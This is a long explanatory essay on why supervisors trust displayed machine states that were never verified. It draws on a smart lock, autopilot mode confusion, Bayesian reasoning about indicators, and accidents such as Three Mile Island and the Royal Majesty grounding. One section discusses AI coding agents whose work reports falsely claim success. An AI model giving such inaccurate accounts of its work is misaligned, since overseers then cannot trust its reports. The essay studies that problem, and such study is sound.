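# How human overseers come to trust displayed system states that were never verified

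## What it means for a displayed state to be unverified

People who supervise machines mostly rely on a display of lamps, dials, status words and messages. The machine itself may be inside an engine casing or in a data centre on another continent. The *displayed state* is whatever the interface shows to be the case, such as "valve closed", "autopilot on" or "file saved", regardless of where that information comes from. A displayed state is unverified when it is not based on an up-to-date reading of the machine itself, taken after the last action. It may still be true, but the person looking at it has weaker grounds for believing it than she probably supposes.

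### A door that shows as locked

In a hypothetical case, a woman in bed taps a button in a phone app to lock the front door. The word "Locked" appears in green, and she goes to sleep. What she has learned about the door depends on the app's rule for showing that word, and there are at least four possible rules.

The app may change the word as soon as it sends the command, which makes the screen feel quick. The green word then shows a *commanded state*, the state someone told the machine to bring about. The door may not be in that state, for example because the command never reached it.

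The app may instead wait for a reply. A small computer in the lock receives the message, runs the motor and sends back an acknowledgement. The word in the app then shows a *reported state*, meaning what a device communicates about its own action or the result. This is stronger evidence than a command alone, since a lock with a dead battery would not have replied, but how much stronger depends on what triggers the reply. One lock might acknowledge that the message arrived, another that the motor ran for its usual two seconds. If the frame has warped and the bolt has hit the metal plate, either acknowledgement would be accurate even though the door is not locked.

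A better lock has a switch that closes only when the bolt is fully out, and the app reads that switch after the motor stops. This gives the app a *confirmed state*, which is a state read after the action from the system that holds it, and not inferred from the command or the report. The act of reading is a *read-back*. Here it confirms only that the bolt is out, while the woman wants to know that the house is shut. If the door is ajar, the bolt still extends and closes the switch, so she also needs a sensor on the door frame.

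Finally, the switch may have closed at eleven o'clock and the lock lost its connection five minutes later. At midnight her son goes out the front door and leaves it unlocked. The word on the phone is still green because the phone has received no update. This is a *stale state*, one that was once confirmed and is still displayed after its source has stopped updating. If the phone had shown the time of the reading beside the word, she could have seen how old it was.

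The four cases look identical on the phone, though they need not. The *Lock* documentation for Home Assistant, a program for running household devices, lists nine states, including "locked", "locking", "jammed", "unavailable" and "unknown". The software can show "locking" between the command and its outcome, and "unavailable" when the lock drops off the network. Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema*, the specification that lock makers follow to work with Google's system, also lists the lock command separately from the states a device may report, and has a separate value for a jammed lock whose position the device cannot determine.

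Even a good vocabulary does not guarantee that a displayed state was verified. In Apple's system, the Home app displays a lock's state based on a value named "current state", according to NRCHKB's *Lock Mechanism*, a guide for hobbyists who connect their own devices. In such a set-up, intermediary software supplies that value and could copy it straight from the command. One user of Homebridge, a program that links other makers' devices to Apple's system, described a related fault in a bug report that Lightrun reposted, with logs from March 2021. Some lock commands arrived as a different type of data from the numbers that the lock software expected. The locks did not move, but Apple's voice assistant and Homebridge's own screen both responded as if the action had succeeded. This is a single complaint, and using an older version of the program fixed the fault, but it shows that a commanded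 state was presented as the real one in someone's home.

### Supervising through a display

The woman with the phone is doing a small-scale version of what engineers call *supervisory control*. A human sets goals, watches a display and steps in from time to time, while a computer does the detailed work through its own sensors and motors. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general instructions and gets summaries back. Pilots work this way with autopilots, and operators with power stations. As the door example shows, the weakness of this arrangement is that instructions and summaries pass through the same computer, so a computer that checks the results of its actions can look the same to the supervisor as one that never does.

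Much of the research concerns modes. A *mode* is a machine setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. In auto-lock mode, for example, a lock's bolt slides out thirty seconds after the door is pulled shut, and in manual mode it does not. *Mode confusion* means that the operator believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another, as when a woman leaves for work counting on auto-lock, unaware that her son switched it off the night before. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods describe how modes make machines more flexible but demand more of their supervisors. A supervisor must know about every option that designers add, and must keep track of which mode is active and what the machine is doing in it. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, failing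 to grasp how the machine behaves in it, and failing to predict what comes next. Only the first is mode confusion in the strict sense, so the term doesn't cover someone who knows that auto-lock is on but doesn't know about the thirty-second delay.

An *automation surprise* occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something she did expect. For example, a user steps outside to collect a parcel and the door automatically locks behind her. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on their studies of airline crews, Woods and Sarter (1998) collected the questions pilots ask when this happens, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The surprise begins with a gap between what the user thinks the automation will do and what it is going to do, and this gap can last a long time before anything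 reveals it.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, by Rushby, proposes a way to find this gap automatically. The machine and the operator's mental model of it are both written down as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions disagree. For the lock, the machine's description would contain a state "closed, bolt due in thirty seconds" and the woman's would not, so the search would find the sequence of events involving the parcel. A designer might use each such sequence to decide what to change in the machine, or a trainer to decide what to change in the instructions. The method depends on somebody supplying an accurate description of what the operator believes.

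*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, after a year in which the green word was always right, the woman leaves for three weeks abroad without trying the handle. Skipping a nightly check is not complacent if the lock fails once in ten thousand nights, because checking that often would waste effort. *Automation bias* is following an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other information, as when she feels a draught in the hall, sees "Locked" on the phone and goes back to bed. Researchers long treated the two as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*, proposed explaining both through attention. It found complacency where people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On that account,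 a supervisor who fails to check may be busy rather than lazy or gullible.

### Agents that describe their own work

A *language model* is a program that produces text in response to text. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Its *trace* records its steps, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Its *work report* is the message in which it tells its user what it did and achieved.

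For many users of coding agents, the display is the agent's work report. These agents may edit files and run commands for a long stretch without anyone watching. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers who hand over a task often return to a report without having followed each action. A second agent that resumes the work later, without the first one's context, depends on similar records, so an unverified statement can pass from one agent to the next, and each may build on it.

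The terms from the front door example also apply to software agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a column for telephone numbers to a customer database. Once the agent issues the instruction, the new column is a commanded state. The message "I have added the column" is a reported state. If the agent or the user then lists the database's columns and finds the new one, the state is confirmed. If a later step restores a backup made before the change and the report still cites the earlier listing, the state is stale.

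A lock app displays "Locked" according to a fixed rule, which an engineer with access to the code can find. A language model writes each sentence of a work report anew, with no fixed rule linking the sentence to the database. The report may say the work succeeded even though the trace contains a read-back showing that the column is missing. Researchers call this mismatch between claimed completion and actual state *false success*. The only way to learn what supports a sentence in the report is to compare it with the records.

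Yang and colleagues did this for disputed claims in real programming sessions. They distinguished claims that conflict with the evidence in the trace from claims that go beyond it, which are unverified but not necessarily false. Of 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 56 remained unresolved because the records did not establish what state the work had been in. A trace contains only what the tools returned, and a tool's reply may be just another acknowledgement. The accuracy of a report is also separate from the success of the task, since an agent can describe an unfinished job correctly or give a wrong account of a job it did well.

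### A wrong display and an unread one

Suppose the woman was certain the front door was locked, but in the morning she comes down and finds it unlocked. There are two quite different explanations.

The app may have shown "Locked" while the bolt was not in place, and she read the display and believed it. The valve light at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, misled its operators in this way because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Alternatively, the app may have correctly shown "Unlocked" all night, but she never looked. In that case, her certainty came from a memory of locking up that was really from the evening before, or from her belief that auto-lock was on.

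The difference between a wrong display and an unread one matters mainly because they need different fixes. A sensor on the bolt corrects a wrong display but does not help someone who is not looking at it. Advice to pay more attention may help when a display goes unread, but it is useless or worse when the display is wrong, because an attentive person takes in the false information more thoroughly.

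Accounts of failures in supervision often use a term such as "overtrust" both for relying on an unverified display and for leaving a display unread. In the cockpit, at least, unread displays seem to be common. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally discover their misunderstanding when the aircraft behaves oddly, for instance by flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays that show what the automation is doing. By then there may be little time left to recover. An unread display doesn't necessarily mean that the crew was careless. Woods and Sarter list weak feedback among the conditions that make surprises most likely, along with automation that acts without a fresh instruction and gaps in the user's understanding of it. For example, a small abbreviation that changes in the corner of a crowded panel can be correct but easy to miss.

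The terms for human error do not map neatly onto the distinction between failing to read a display and failing to verify it. Mode confusion often involves an unread display, because the panel shows the true mode while the operator relies on her memory of what she selected. Automation bias causes harm when the cue is wrong. Complacency can lead to either failure, depending on whether the person has stopped reading the display or stopped checking whether it is correct.

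### Kinds of evidence

To tell which failure occurred, an investigator needs to know what state the machine was in, what the display showed and what the person believed, all at the same moment. Few methods provide all three. Theoretical work such as Rushby's can establish where a person's belief about a machine could differ from its actual state, but not how often this happens. Accident investigators can often reconstruct the machine and the display in detail, and they study people under stakes that no experimenter could impose. But they have to infer what the person believed, sometimes after that person has died, and they see only cases that ended badly. They also know the outcome, and Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers of an accident will remark that all the necessary data was available, which is easy to see once they know which data mattered.

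Their own evidence on pilots forms what they call a funnel. Crews show the problems directly in full simulator missions, the same breakdowns occasionally occur in ordinary flying, mostly without consequence, and a small number contribute to near misses and accidents. In a simulator, the experimenter can also ask pilots what they expect the aircraft to do next and compare the answer with what it does. Laboratory experiments allow more control, since researchers can vary how reliable a system is and measure how often people check it, but the tasks are simple and the participants risk nothing.

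With AI agents the evidence is different, because computers record so much. In a controlled test, the experimenter can read the database after the agent has finished and compare it with the agent's message. This measures how often the display is wrong, but not whether anyone would have believed it. Records of real sessions include users' reactions, but users don't complain about false claims they never questioned, so Yang and colleagues annotated a random sample of reports as well as the disputed ones. User studies come closest to measuring belief, because researchers watch people decide whether to check an agent's work. However, someone who accepts the work without checking may trust the agent, or may have decided that the task wasn't important enough to check.

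## Theory: what a display can prove, and where it misleads

A reading on a display is evidence about a machine, much as a test result is evidence about a patient. Probability theory can measure how strongly that evidence supports the state the display shows. Separate work in computer science examines accurate displays that still leave the operator wrong about what the machine will do next.

### How far a reading should change a belief

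Suppose an operator in a control room tries to close a valve, and valves of this type stick open 5% of the time. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Before she looks at any display, the chance that the valve is stuck is 5%. How much a reading of "closed" should change that figure depends on the reading's *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of getting the reading if the valve has closed, divided by the chance of getting it if the valve has stuck. If the ratio is 1, the reading is equally likely in both cases and should not change her estimate.

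A light driven by the command has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because it comes on when the operator presses the button, whatever the valve does. If the valve sticks in 50 of 1,000 closings, the light still reads "closed" all 1,000 times, so an operator who sees it faces the same 5% chance of a stuck valve as before she looked. The light at Three Mile Island was of this kind.

Now put a position sensor on the valve, and suppose that it reads "closed" for 98% of closed valves and for 2% of stuck ones. Its likelihood ratio is 98 divided by 2, or 49. Of the 950 valves that close, the sensor reads "closed" for 931. Of the 50 that stick, it reads "closed" for one. An operator who sees "closed" is therefore looking at one of 932 valves, only one of which is stuck, and the chance of trouble has dropped to about 0.1%. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

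odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

Here the odds that the valve has closed start at 19 to 1, and the reading raises them to 931 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the sensor. If half of all closings failed, the same reading would leave a 2% chance that the valve was stuck.

An acknowledgement from the valve's motor, which is a reported state, is usually stronger evidence than the light and weaker than the sensor. Suppose the motor always acknowledges when the valve closes, but also does so in 80% of the cases where the valve sticks, because the motor runs normally even though the stem is broken. The ratio is then 1.25, and the acknowledgement lowers the chance of a stuck valve from 5% to about 4%, mostly by ruling out a dead motor.

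An operator can't discover these ratios by noting how often a display is right. The command light is right in 95% of closings. On a valve that sticks only once in 1,000 closings, it would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than the position sensor at 98%. But that accuracy comes entirely from the valve's reliability, and a painted sign reading "closed" would be right just as often. The light is wrong every time the valve sticks, which is when the operator needs it. Someone who has worked with it for years may have seen thousands of correct readings and reasonably come to trust it, even though the light would have shown the same thing each time if the valve had stuck.

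A reading also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Suppose closed valves come open at a rate of 1% an hour, and the sensor's cable fails just after a correct reading. Ten hours later the panel still reads "closed", but there is a nearly 10% chance that the valve has since opened. The panel would read "closed" whether or not the valve had opened, so the reading's likelihood ratio is 1 for anything that happened after the cable failed.

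### Two indicators with a common cause

An operator who doubts one indicator will look for another. If she has two position sensors that fail independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, giving 49 × 49 = 2,401. In a million closings, the valve sticks in 50,000. One sensor wrongly reads "closed" in 1,000 of those cases, and both do in only 20. When both read "closed", the chance that the valve is stuck is about one in 46,000.

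But suppose the two indicators are a lamp on the panel and a line in the computer's log, and both take their value from a single sensor. Whenever the sensor is wrong, both are wrong, so the 1,000 missed valves remain 1,000. Multiplying by 49 a second time would be a mistake. The correct multiplier is the log's likelihood ratio given the lamp's reading, which is 1, because once the lamp reads "closed", the log will read "closed" whatever the valve is doing. The two indicators have a *common cause*, a shared source or fault that can make them wrong together, and they amount to one piece of evidence.

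Two sensors may share only some of their faults. For example, two separate switches might be screwed to the same bracket, and both would read "closed" if it slipped. If half of each sensor's false "closed" readings come from such a shared fault, the pair misses about 505 stuck valves in a million closings. The second sensor then halves the number of misses, whereas a fully independent one would cut it fifty-fold.

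Two indicators can share a cause that is hard to notice. An operator who remembers pressing a button and then sees the command light come on may feel that the light has confirmed her memory, but both come from the same press. Likewise, when a second AI agent repeats what it read in a first agent's report, the user still has only one piece of evidence. Querying the database would add evidence, because the result could contradict the report. In each case it helps to ask what the second indicator would have shown if the first had been wrong.

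### A true display that leaves something out

Even an infallible sensor shows only what it measures, and what the machine does next may depend on something else. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method for finding displays with this weakness. Rushby cites their *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (2000) as an example of the problem in an autopilot then in use, where pilots could not accurately predict what some of their actions would do.

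The analyst first describes the machine as a *state machine*, which is a list of the states it can be in and, for each state, the events that move it to another. Next she describes what the user believes about the machine in the same form. This description is normally smaller, because people leave out what they think they can ignore. She also notes what the display shows in each of the machine's states and which of those states the user has to tell apart to do the job. Then she starts both descriptions in matching states, applies every event to both, and records each combination of states they reach. She looks for combinations in which the user's description and the machine disagree, and for pairs of machine states that look the same on the display although the user needs to tell them apart.

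A small invented machine shows both faults. A valve has one button and a position sensor that is never wrong, and its display reads "Open" or "Closed". Its controller has three states:

- *Open*. Pressing the button closes the valve and holds it closed.
- *Closed and held*. The valve stays closed even if the pressure rises. Pressing the button opens it. After eight hours, the controller switches by itself to the automatic state, in case someone has forgotten about the valve.
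- *Closed on automatic*. Pressing the button opens the valve, and so does a rise in pressure above a set limit.

The operator believes in a simpler model, in which the valve is either open or closed and only the button changes it. The following run starts with the valve open.

| Event | Machine | Display | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open | Open | Open |
| She presses the button | Closed and held | Closed | Closed |
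| Eight hours pass | Closed on automatic | Closed | Closed |
| Pressure passes the limit | Open | Open | Closed |

In the last row, the operator's belief no longer matches the state of the machine. The display is still correct, and she will discover her mistake if she happens to look at it. By then, a technician may have opened the pipe further down because she told him that the valve was closed.

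Training operators is not enough to solve this problem. An operator who knows about all three states and the eight-hour rule can keep track of the time if she closed the valve herself. But a colleague who comes on shift at noon and sees "Closed" cannot tell which of the two closed states the valve is in, however well he knows the machine. A rise in pressure would open the valve in only one of them. The display has to distinguish the two states, for instance by reading "Closed, held" or "Closed, automatic".

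States need different labels only when the user has to act differently in them or expect something different to follow. If the controller also recorded whether its motor was warm or cold, but behaved identically in both cases, the operator would lose nothing by not seeing that record.

### Palmer's altitude deviation

The best-known case in this literature comes from a flight simulator. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described it in "Oops, it didn't arm" (1995), and Rushby retells it. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and this was one of five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude.

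The autopilot has several *pitch modes*, which determine how the aircraft climbs. In one the pilot sets a rate of climb, and in another an airspeed. A separate function, altitude capture, makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude when armed. Near that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to another pitch mode, labelled ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This switch also disarms altitude capture. If the pilot then selects one of the ordinary climbing modes, the aircraft stops levelling off and nothing prevents it from climbing past the chosen altitude.

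The crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after breaking off a landing, and controllers cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the air speed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered its altitude capture mode, ALT CAP. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which took the autopilot out of ALT CAP. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked. He pressed the autopilot's altitude hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude".

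The pilot's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed, and he cancelled it himself by turning the wheel. The display was correct throughout. When the autopilot entered ALT CAP, one window showed the new mode, and the window for armed functions, which had shown "ALT", went blank. According to a short outline of the event, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looked at the mode display before he reached for the wheel, and the mode changed as he was reaching. If so, he read the display correctly, but what he read was out of date by the time he acted on it.

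Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, used diagrams to show how a design review could have revealed the trap. They gave the pilot a plausible mental model with three states: the aircraft is holding its altitude, a capture is active, or no capture is active. Their simplified version of the real system has four, because "capture active" covers both the armed capture and the ALT CAP mode. They drew a box around those two states and compared the arrows leaving it with the arrows in the pilot's model. In the pilot's model, choosing a new climbing mode during a capture leaves the capture active, but in the real system it may end the capture, depending on which of the two states the autopilot is in.

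For anything larger than this, people comparing diagrams by eye will miss things, so Rushby proposed leaving the comparison to a program. He used Murφ, a tool from Stanford University that works through every state a system can reach. He described the autopilot with only two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed, and added a third for the pilot's belief that a capture is in force. That belief changes when the pilot presses the capture button and when the aircraft reaches its altitude, but not when the aircraft gets near it. Rushby then stated a condition that should always hold: the pilot believes a capture is in force exactly when the capture is actually armed or the autopilot is in ALT CAP.

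Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the period. The violation occurs when the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed. Essentially the same sequence had occurred in the simulator.

The repairs were more instructive. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the case by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft holds its altitude. When Rushby put this change into his description, the program found a new surprise. A pilot who pressed the altitude hold button during a climb would now disarm the capture while still believing it to be armed. The hand analysis had not reported this. Rushby changed the design again, and the program found another surprise: a second press of the capture button after the autopilot had entered ALT CAP would disarm the capture, but the aircraft would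 continue levelling off. The search found no more errors once he made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. The final system has only seven states, yet the search found another fault after each of two reasonable repairs, so designers of real autopilots have little reason to rely on inspection alone. In *Murphi busts an altitude*, Palmer (1999) himself used the same tool to analyse an automation surprise.

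Rushby also tested whether a display could correct a forgetful pilot's beliefs. He added an event, "whoops", that can flip the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. This alone produced numerous errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed and, before each action, had the pilot update her belief to match it. Murφ then found no case in the repaired design in which the pilot's belief was wrong after one of her own actions.

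### What these proofs leave out

The light in that test was always correct because Rushby gave it no variable of its own. Wherever the pilot consults it, his description copies in the autopilot's actual setting. A real light is wired to a source, which may be the pilot's command. If a light on the original autopilot came on when the pilot pressed the capture button and went out only when she pressed it again, it would still be on after ALT CAP had disarmed the capture. A pilot who consulted it would find her mistaken belief confirmed, because the light and the belief both come from the same button press.

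An analyst could catch this by giving the light its own variable and rules, but she would have to suspect the wiring first. She could also model a sensor that sometimes fails. The program would then show that a mismatch is possible, which is true of almost any sensor, but not how often to expect one. She would need the likelihood ratio and the valve's failure rate to estimate that.

The description of the machine may also be wrong. Rushby said he had no idea whether his version matched the real autopilots, since his aim was to explain the approach. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describes such proofs as applying to an appropriately scaled model of a system. A description that leaves things out can still be useful for finding faults. Rushby's allows some physically impossible sequences of events, such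 as reaching an altitude and then approaching it. This can produce false alarms, but if none of the sequences it allows leads to the kind of error he was checking for, the possible ones won't either.

The user's beliefs are the weakest part of the analysis. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby and colleagues used a generic one, which an analyst can derive from training manuals or from a simple requirement, such as that a button should work as a toggle. But real pilots differ in how well they understand automation. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, 202 airline pilots explained five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across the events. A single assumed model can't represent a group in which about four in five people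 fail to explain an event fully, especially as they may be wrong in different ways.

If the search finds a sequence that would surprise a pilot with a plausible belief, the designer has learned something useful, even if only some pilots hold that belief. If it finds nothing, the design is guaranteed safe only for pilots who hold the assumed belief. Rushby presented the method as a way to find faults, not to prove that there are none.

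His approach also leaves out attention, as he acknowledged, and treats time only as an order of events. A pilot who has ten seconds to notice a blank window counts the same as one who has a tenth of a second. The test with the light treats looking at the light and acting on it as a single step, so nothing can happen in between. In the simulator, if the short outline is right, the mode changed between looking and acting. The repaired design would have handled this because its capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude, but another design could pass the same test and still surprise a pilot who had already begun to act. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the exhaustive search with a simulation that runs through time and can represent such delays.

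## Accident investigations: a valve, a ship and a power grid

Rushby's program could show that a pilot might form a false belief about an autopilot, but not that any pilot had. Accident investigators work backwards from the damage through logs, wreckage and testimony. In each of the three accidents below, operators held a false belief about their system for between 1.5 and 36 hours, while correct information was available in the same room or by telephone.

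### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened and let steam escape through a drain pipe. If the relief valve failed to close, operators could stop the flow with a backup valve in the same line, called the block valve.

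Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor's water, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it was meant to. The reactor shut down seconds later and the pressure fell again. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the water that cooled the reactor drained away.

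An electromagnet called a solenoid opened the valve when it received power. A light on the control panel showed whether that power was on, though secondary accounts differ on what drove the light. Once the pressure had dropped, the control system cut the power, the light went out, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light correctly showed the state that the control system had commanded, but no sensor connected it to the valve's moving parts.

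The operators had other evidence about the valve. Steam escaping through it heated the drain pipe, where a sensor measured the temperature. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. Another required operators to close the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. During the accident the recorded temperature peaked at 285°F.

William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered seeing a pipe temperature of about 230°F and thought little of it. The pipe was always hot because the relief valve or one of its neighbours leaked slightly. The plant's logs showed around 198°F on ordinary days, and he could recall readings just over 200°F. The relief valve had also just opened, so he expected some leftover heat.

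His first reason shows how a warning can lose its effect. The procedure told operators to close the block valve when the pipe temperature reached 130°F, but the plant had been running well above that limit, and they had grown used to seeing it exceeded without harm. The leftover-heat explanation was sensible in the first few minutes but became weaker the longer the pipe stayed hot. It also assumed that the relief valve had closed, which the temperature should have led him to question.

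The operators' reliance on a different gauge, which showed the water level in the pressurizer rising, did more damage. Instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the system. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, saw the level climbing and concluded that the pumps were overfilling the system. About two and a half minutes after they started, he shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

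The gauge accurately showed the water level in the pressurizer, but that level rose as the reactor emptied. Water was boiling inside the reactor, and the steam bubbles were pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The operators used the level there to judge how much water the whole system held, and no instrument measured the depth of water over the reactor's core. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

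Further signs followed, starting at 4:11 with an alarm for high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. An instrument later showed that the water there was more than six feet deep. At 4:20 the neutron count inside the core was higher than normal because steam was displacing water. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. Pressure was also falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, later testified that he had never seen the two move in opposite directions like that.

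Each of these signs came with a separate problem that the operators had to deal with. Frederick did not know where the water in the sump had come from and feared that it was radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were moving it to another building. The shaking could have wrecked the coolant pumps, so the crew turned off two at 5:14 and two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. Each decision makes sense on its own. The operators were also dealing with more than a hundred alarms that had gone off within minutes. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, testified that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it was giving them no useful information.

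The same panel also had a correct display that nobody had read. After the main pumps stopped, emergency pumps came on to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the water. Two lights showed that these valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. About eight minutes into the accident, Faust scanned the panel, saw that the valves were closed and opened them. The delay distracted the crew but made no significant difference to the outcome. The operators could discover the closed valves by reading the panel's lights, but they could not discover the stuck relief valve that way.

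The crew finally shut the block valve at 6:22, and the pressure began to rise. Investigators never established who prompted them to do it. During a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know and sent someone to find out, and the answer came back that it was shut. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the incoming shift had suggested closing it, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. If the second account is right, the operators may have fixed the fault without first understanding it. By the time the valve was shut, the water had fallen below the top of the core, and the fuel kept overheating because nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for nearly another hour.

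The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, attributed the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. It found that equipment failures had helped keep the staff from recognising the state of the plant, that their training had left them unprepared, and that their own improper decisions had made a minor event serious. The valve's indicator light was therefore one cause among several. The core would have stayed covered if the operators had ignored the light but left the emergency pumps running.

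### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Another crew had already faced almost the same situation. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was half a year old and had a reactor from the same manufacturer, lost the water supply to a steam generator. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and then failed to close. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, attributed the failure to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. According to another NRC document, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

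Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse. His crew also saw the pressurizer level rise while the pressure dropped, and at first they cut back the emergency water. After about twenty minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The plant suffered no serious damage. It had been running at only 9% of full power, while the Three Mile Island reactor had been at 97%, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown and the crew had more time to correct their mistake.

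The similarity between the Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island events makes it hard to blame the later accident on one unusually careless crew. Derivan compares the two in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* and describes their beginnings as almost identical. His view is close to that of the Kemeny commission, which also faulted the training. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned within the company that a similar event at full power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before their own valve stuck.

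Operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland were even faster when a relief valve stuck open in 1974. They reportedly diagnosed the fault in about three minutes, and only had to look at a mechanical indicator of the valve's position in the control room. The three crews with a stuck valve thus took roughly 3, 20 and 142 minutes to identify it or close it off, and the fastest crew had a display of the valve's confirmed position. One would expect this if the indicator matters, but the plants also differed in design, power level and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the indicator. After 1979, American regulators required plants to give operators a reliable indication of the valve's actual position.

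### The Royal Majesty, 1995

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, in clear weather and calm seas. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

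About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came apart at the connector. Crew members could trip over the cable on the roof of the bridge, and someone had painted over it at least twice, but the NTSB could not establish what had pulled it loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which works out a ship's present position from its last known position, speed and heading. The receiver got the speed from the ship's log and the heading from its gyrocompass, but it did not account for the wind and current that were pushing the ship to the west.

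The stale position estimate kept moving steadily towards Boston at a believable speed. If it had frozen on the screen, it would have looked wrong within minutes, and the autopilot had an alarm for that. The autopilot steered to keep the estimated position on the planned track while the ship slid sideways.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on its small screen, for dead reckoning and for the loss of a satellite solution. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its output for a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a receiver without a signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The two manufacturers had followed the same data standard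 but made different assumptions about it. As a result, the console switched from satellite positions to estimates without any visible change.

The officers later testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on other occasions, but had not noticed them on this voyage. Yet they read the ship's position from the receiver every hour, and the letters were on the same screen as the coordinates. The receiver's display was accurate, but the console wrongly presented an estimate as a satellite position.

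The regular checks could not have revealed the error. Company rules called for a check of the ship's position at least every thirty minutes, and the captain required his officers to mark the position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the receiver. When the captain came to the bridge, he compared the marks on the chart with the map on the radar screen, and they agreed because both relied on the same receiver.

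| What the officers could consult | What it drew on |
|---|---|
| Hourly marks on the paper chart | Coordinates copied from the satellite receiver |
| Ship's position on the radar map | Coordinates sent by the satellite receiver |
| Position alarm | The receiver's estimate, compared with the autopilot's estimate |
| Loran-C, an older radio navigation system | Radio stations on land |
| Depth sounder | Echoes from the sea floor |
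| Radar echoes and lookouts | Buoys, lights and coastline |

The autopilot made its own estimate of the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was an independent check only while the receiver had satellites. Once the receiver had fallen back on dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same speed log and compass and left out the same drift, so they continued to match and the alarm did not sound as the ship went off course.

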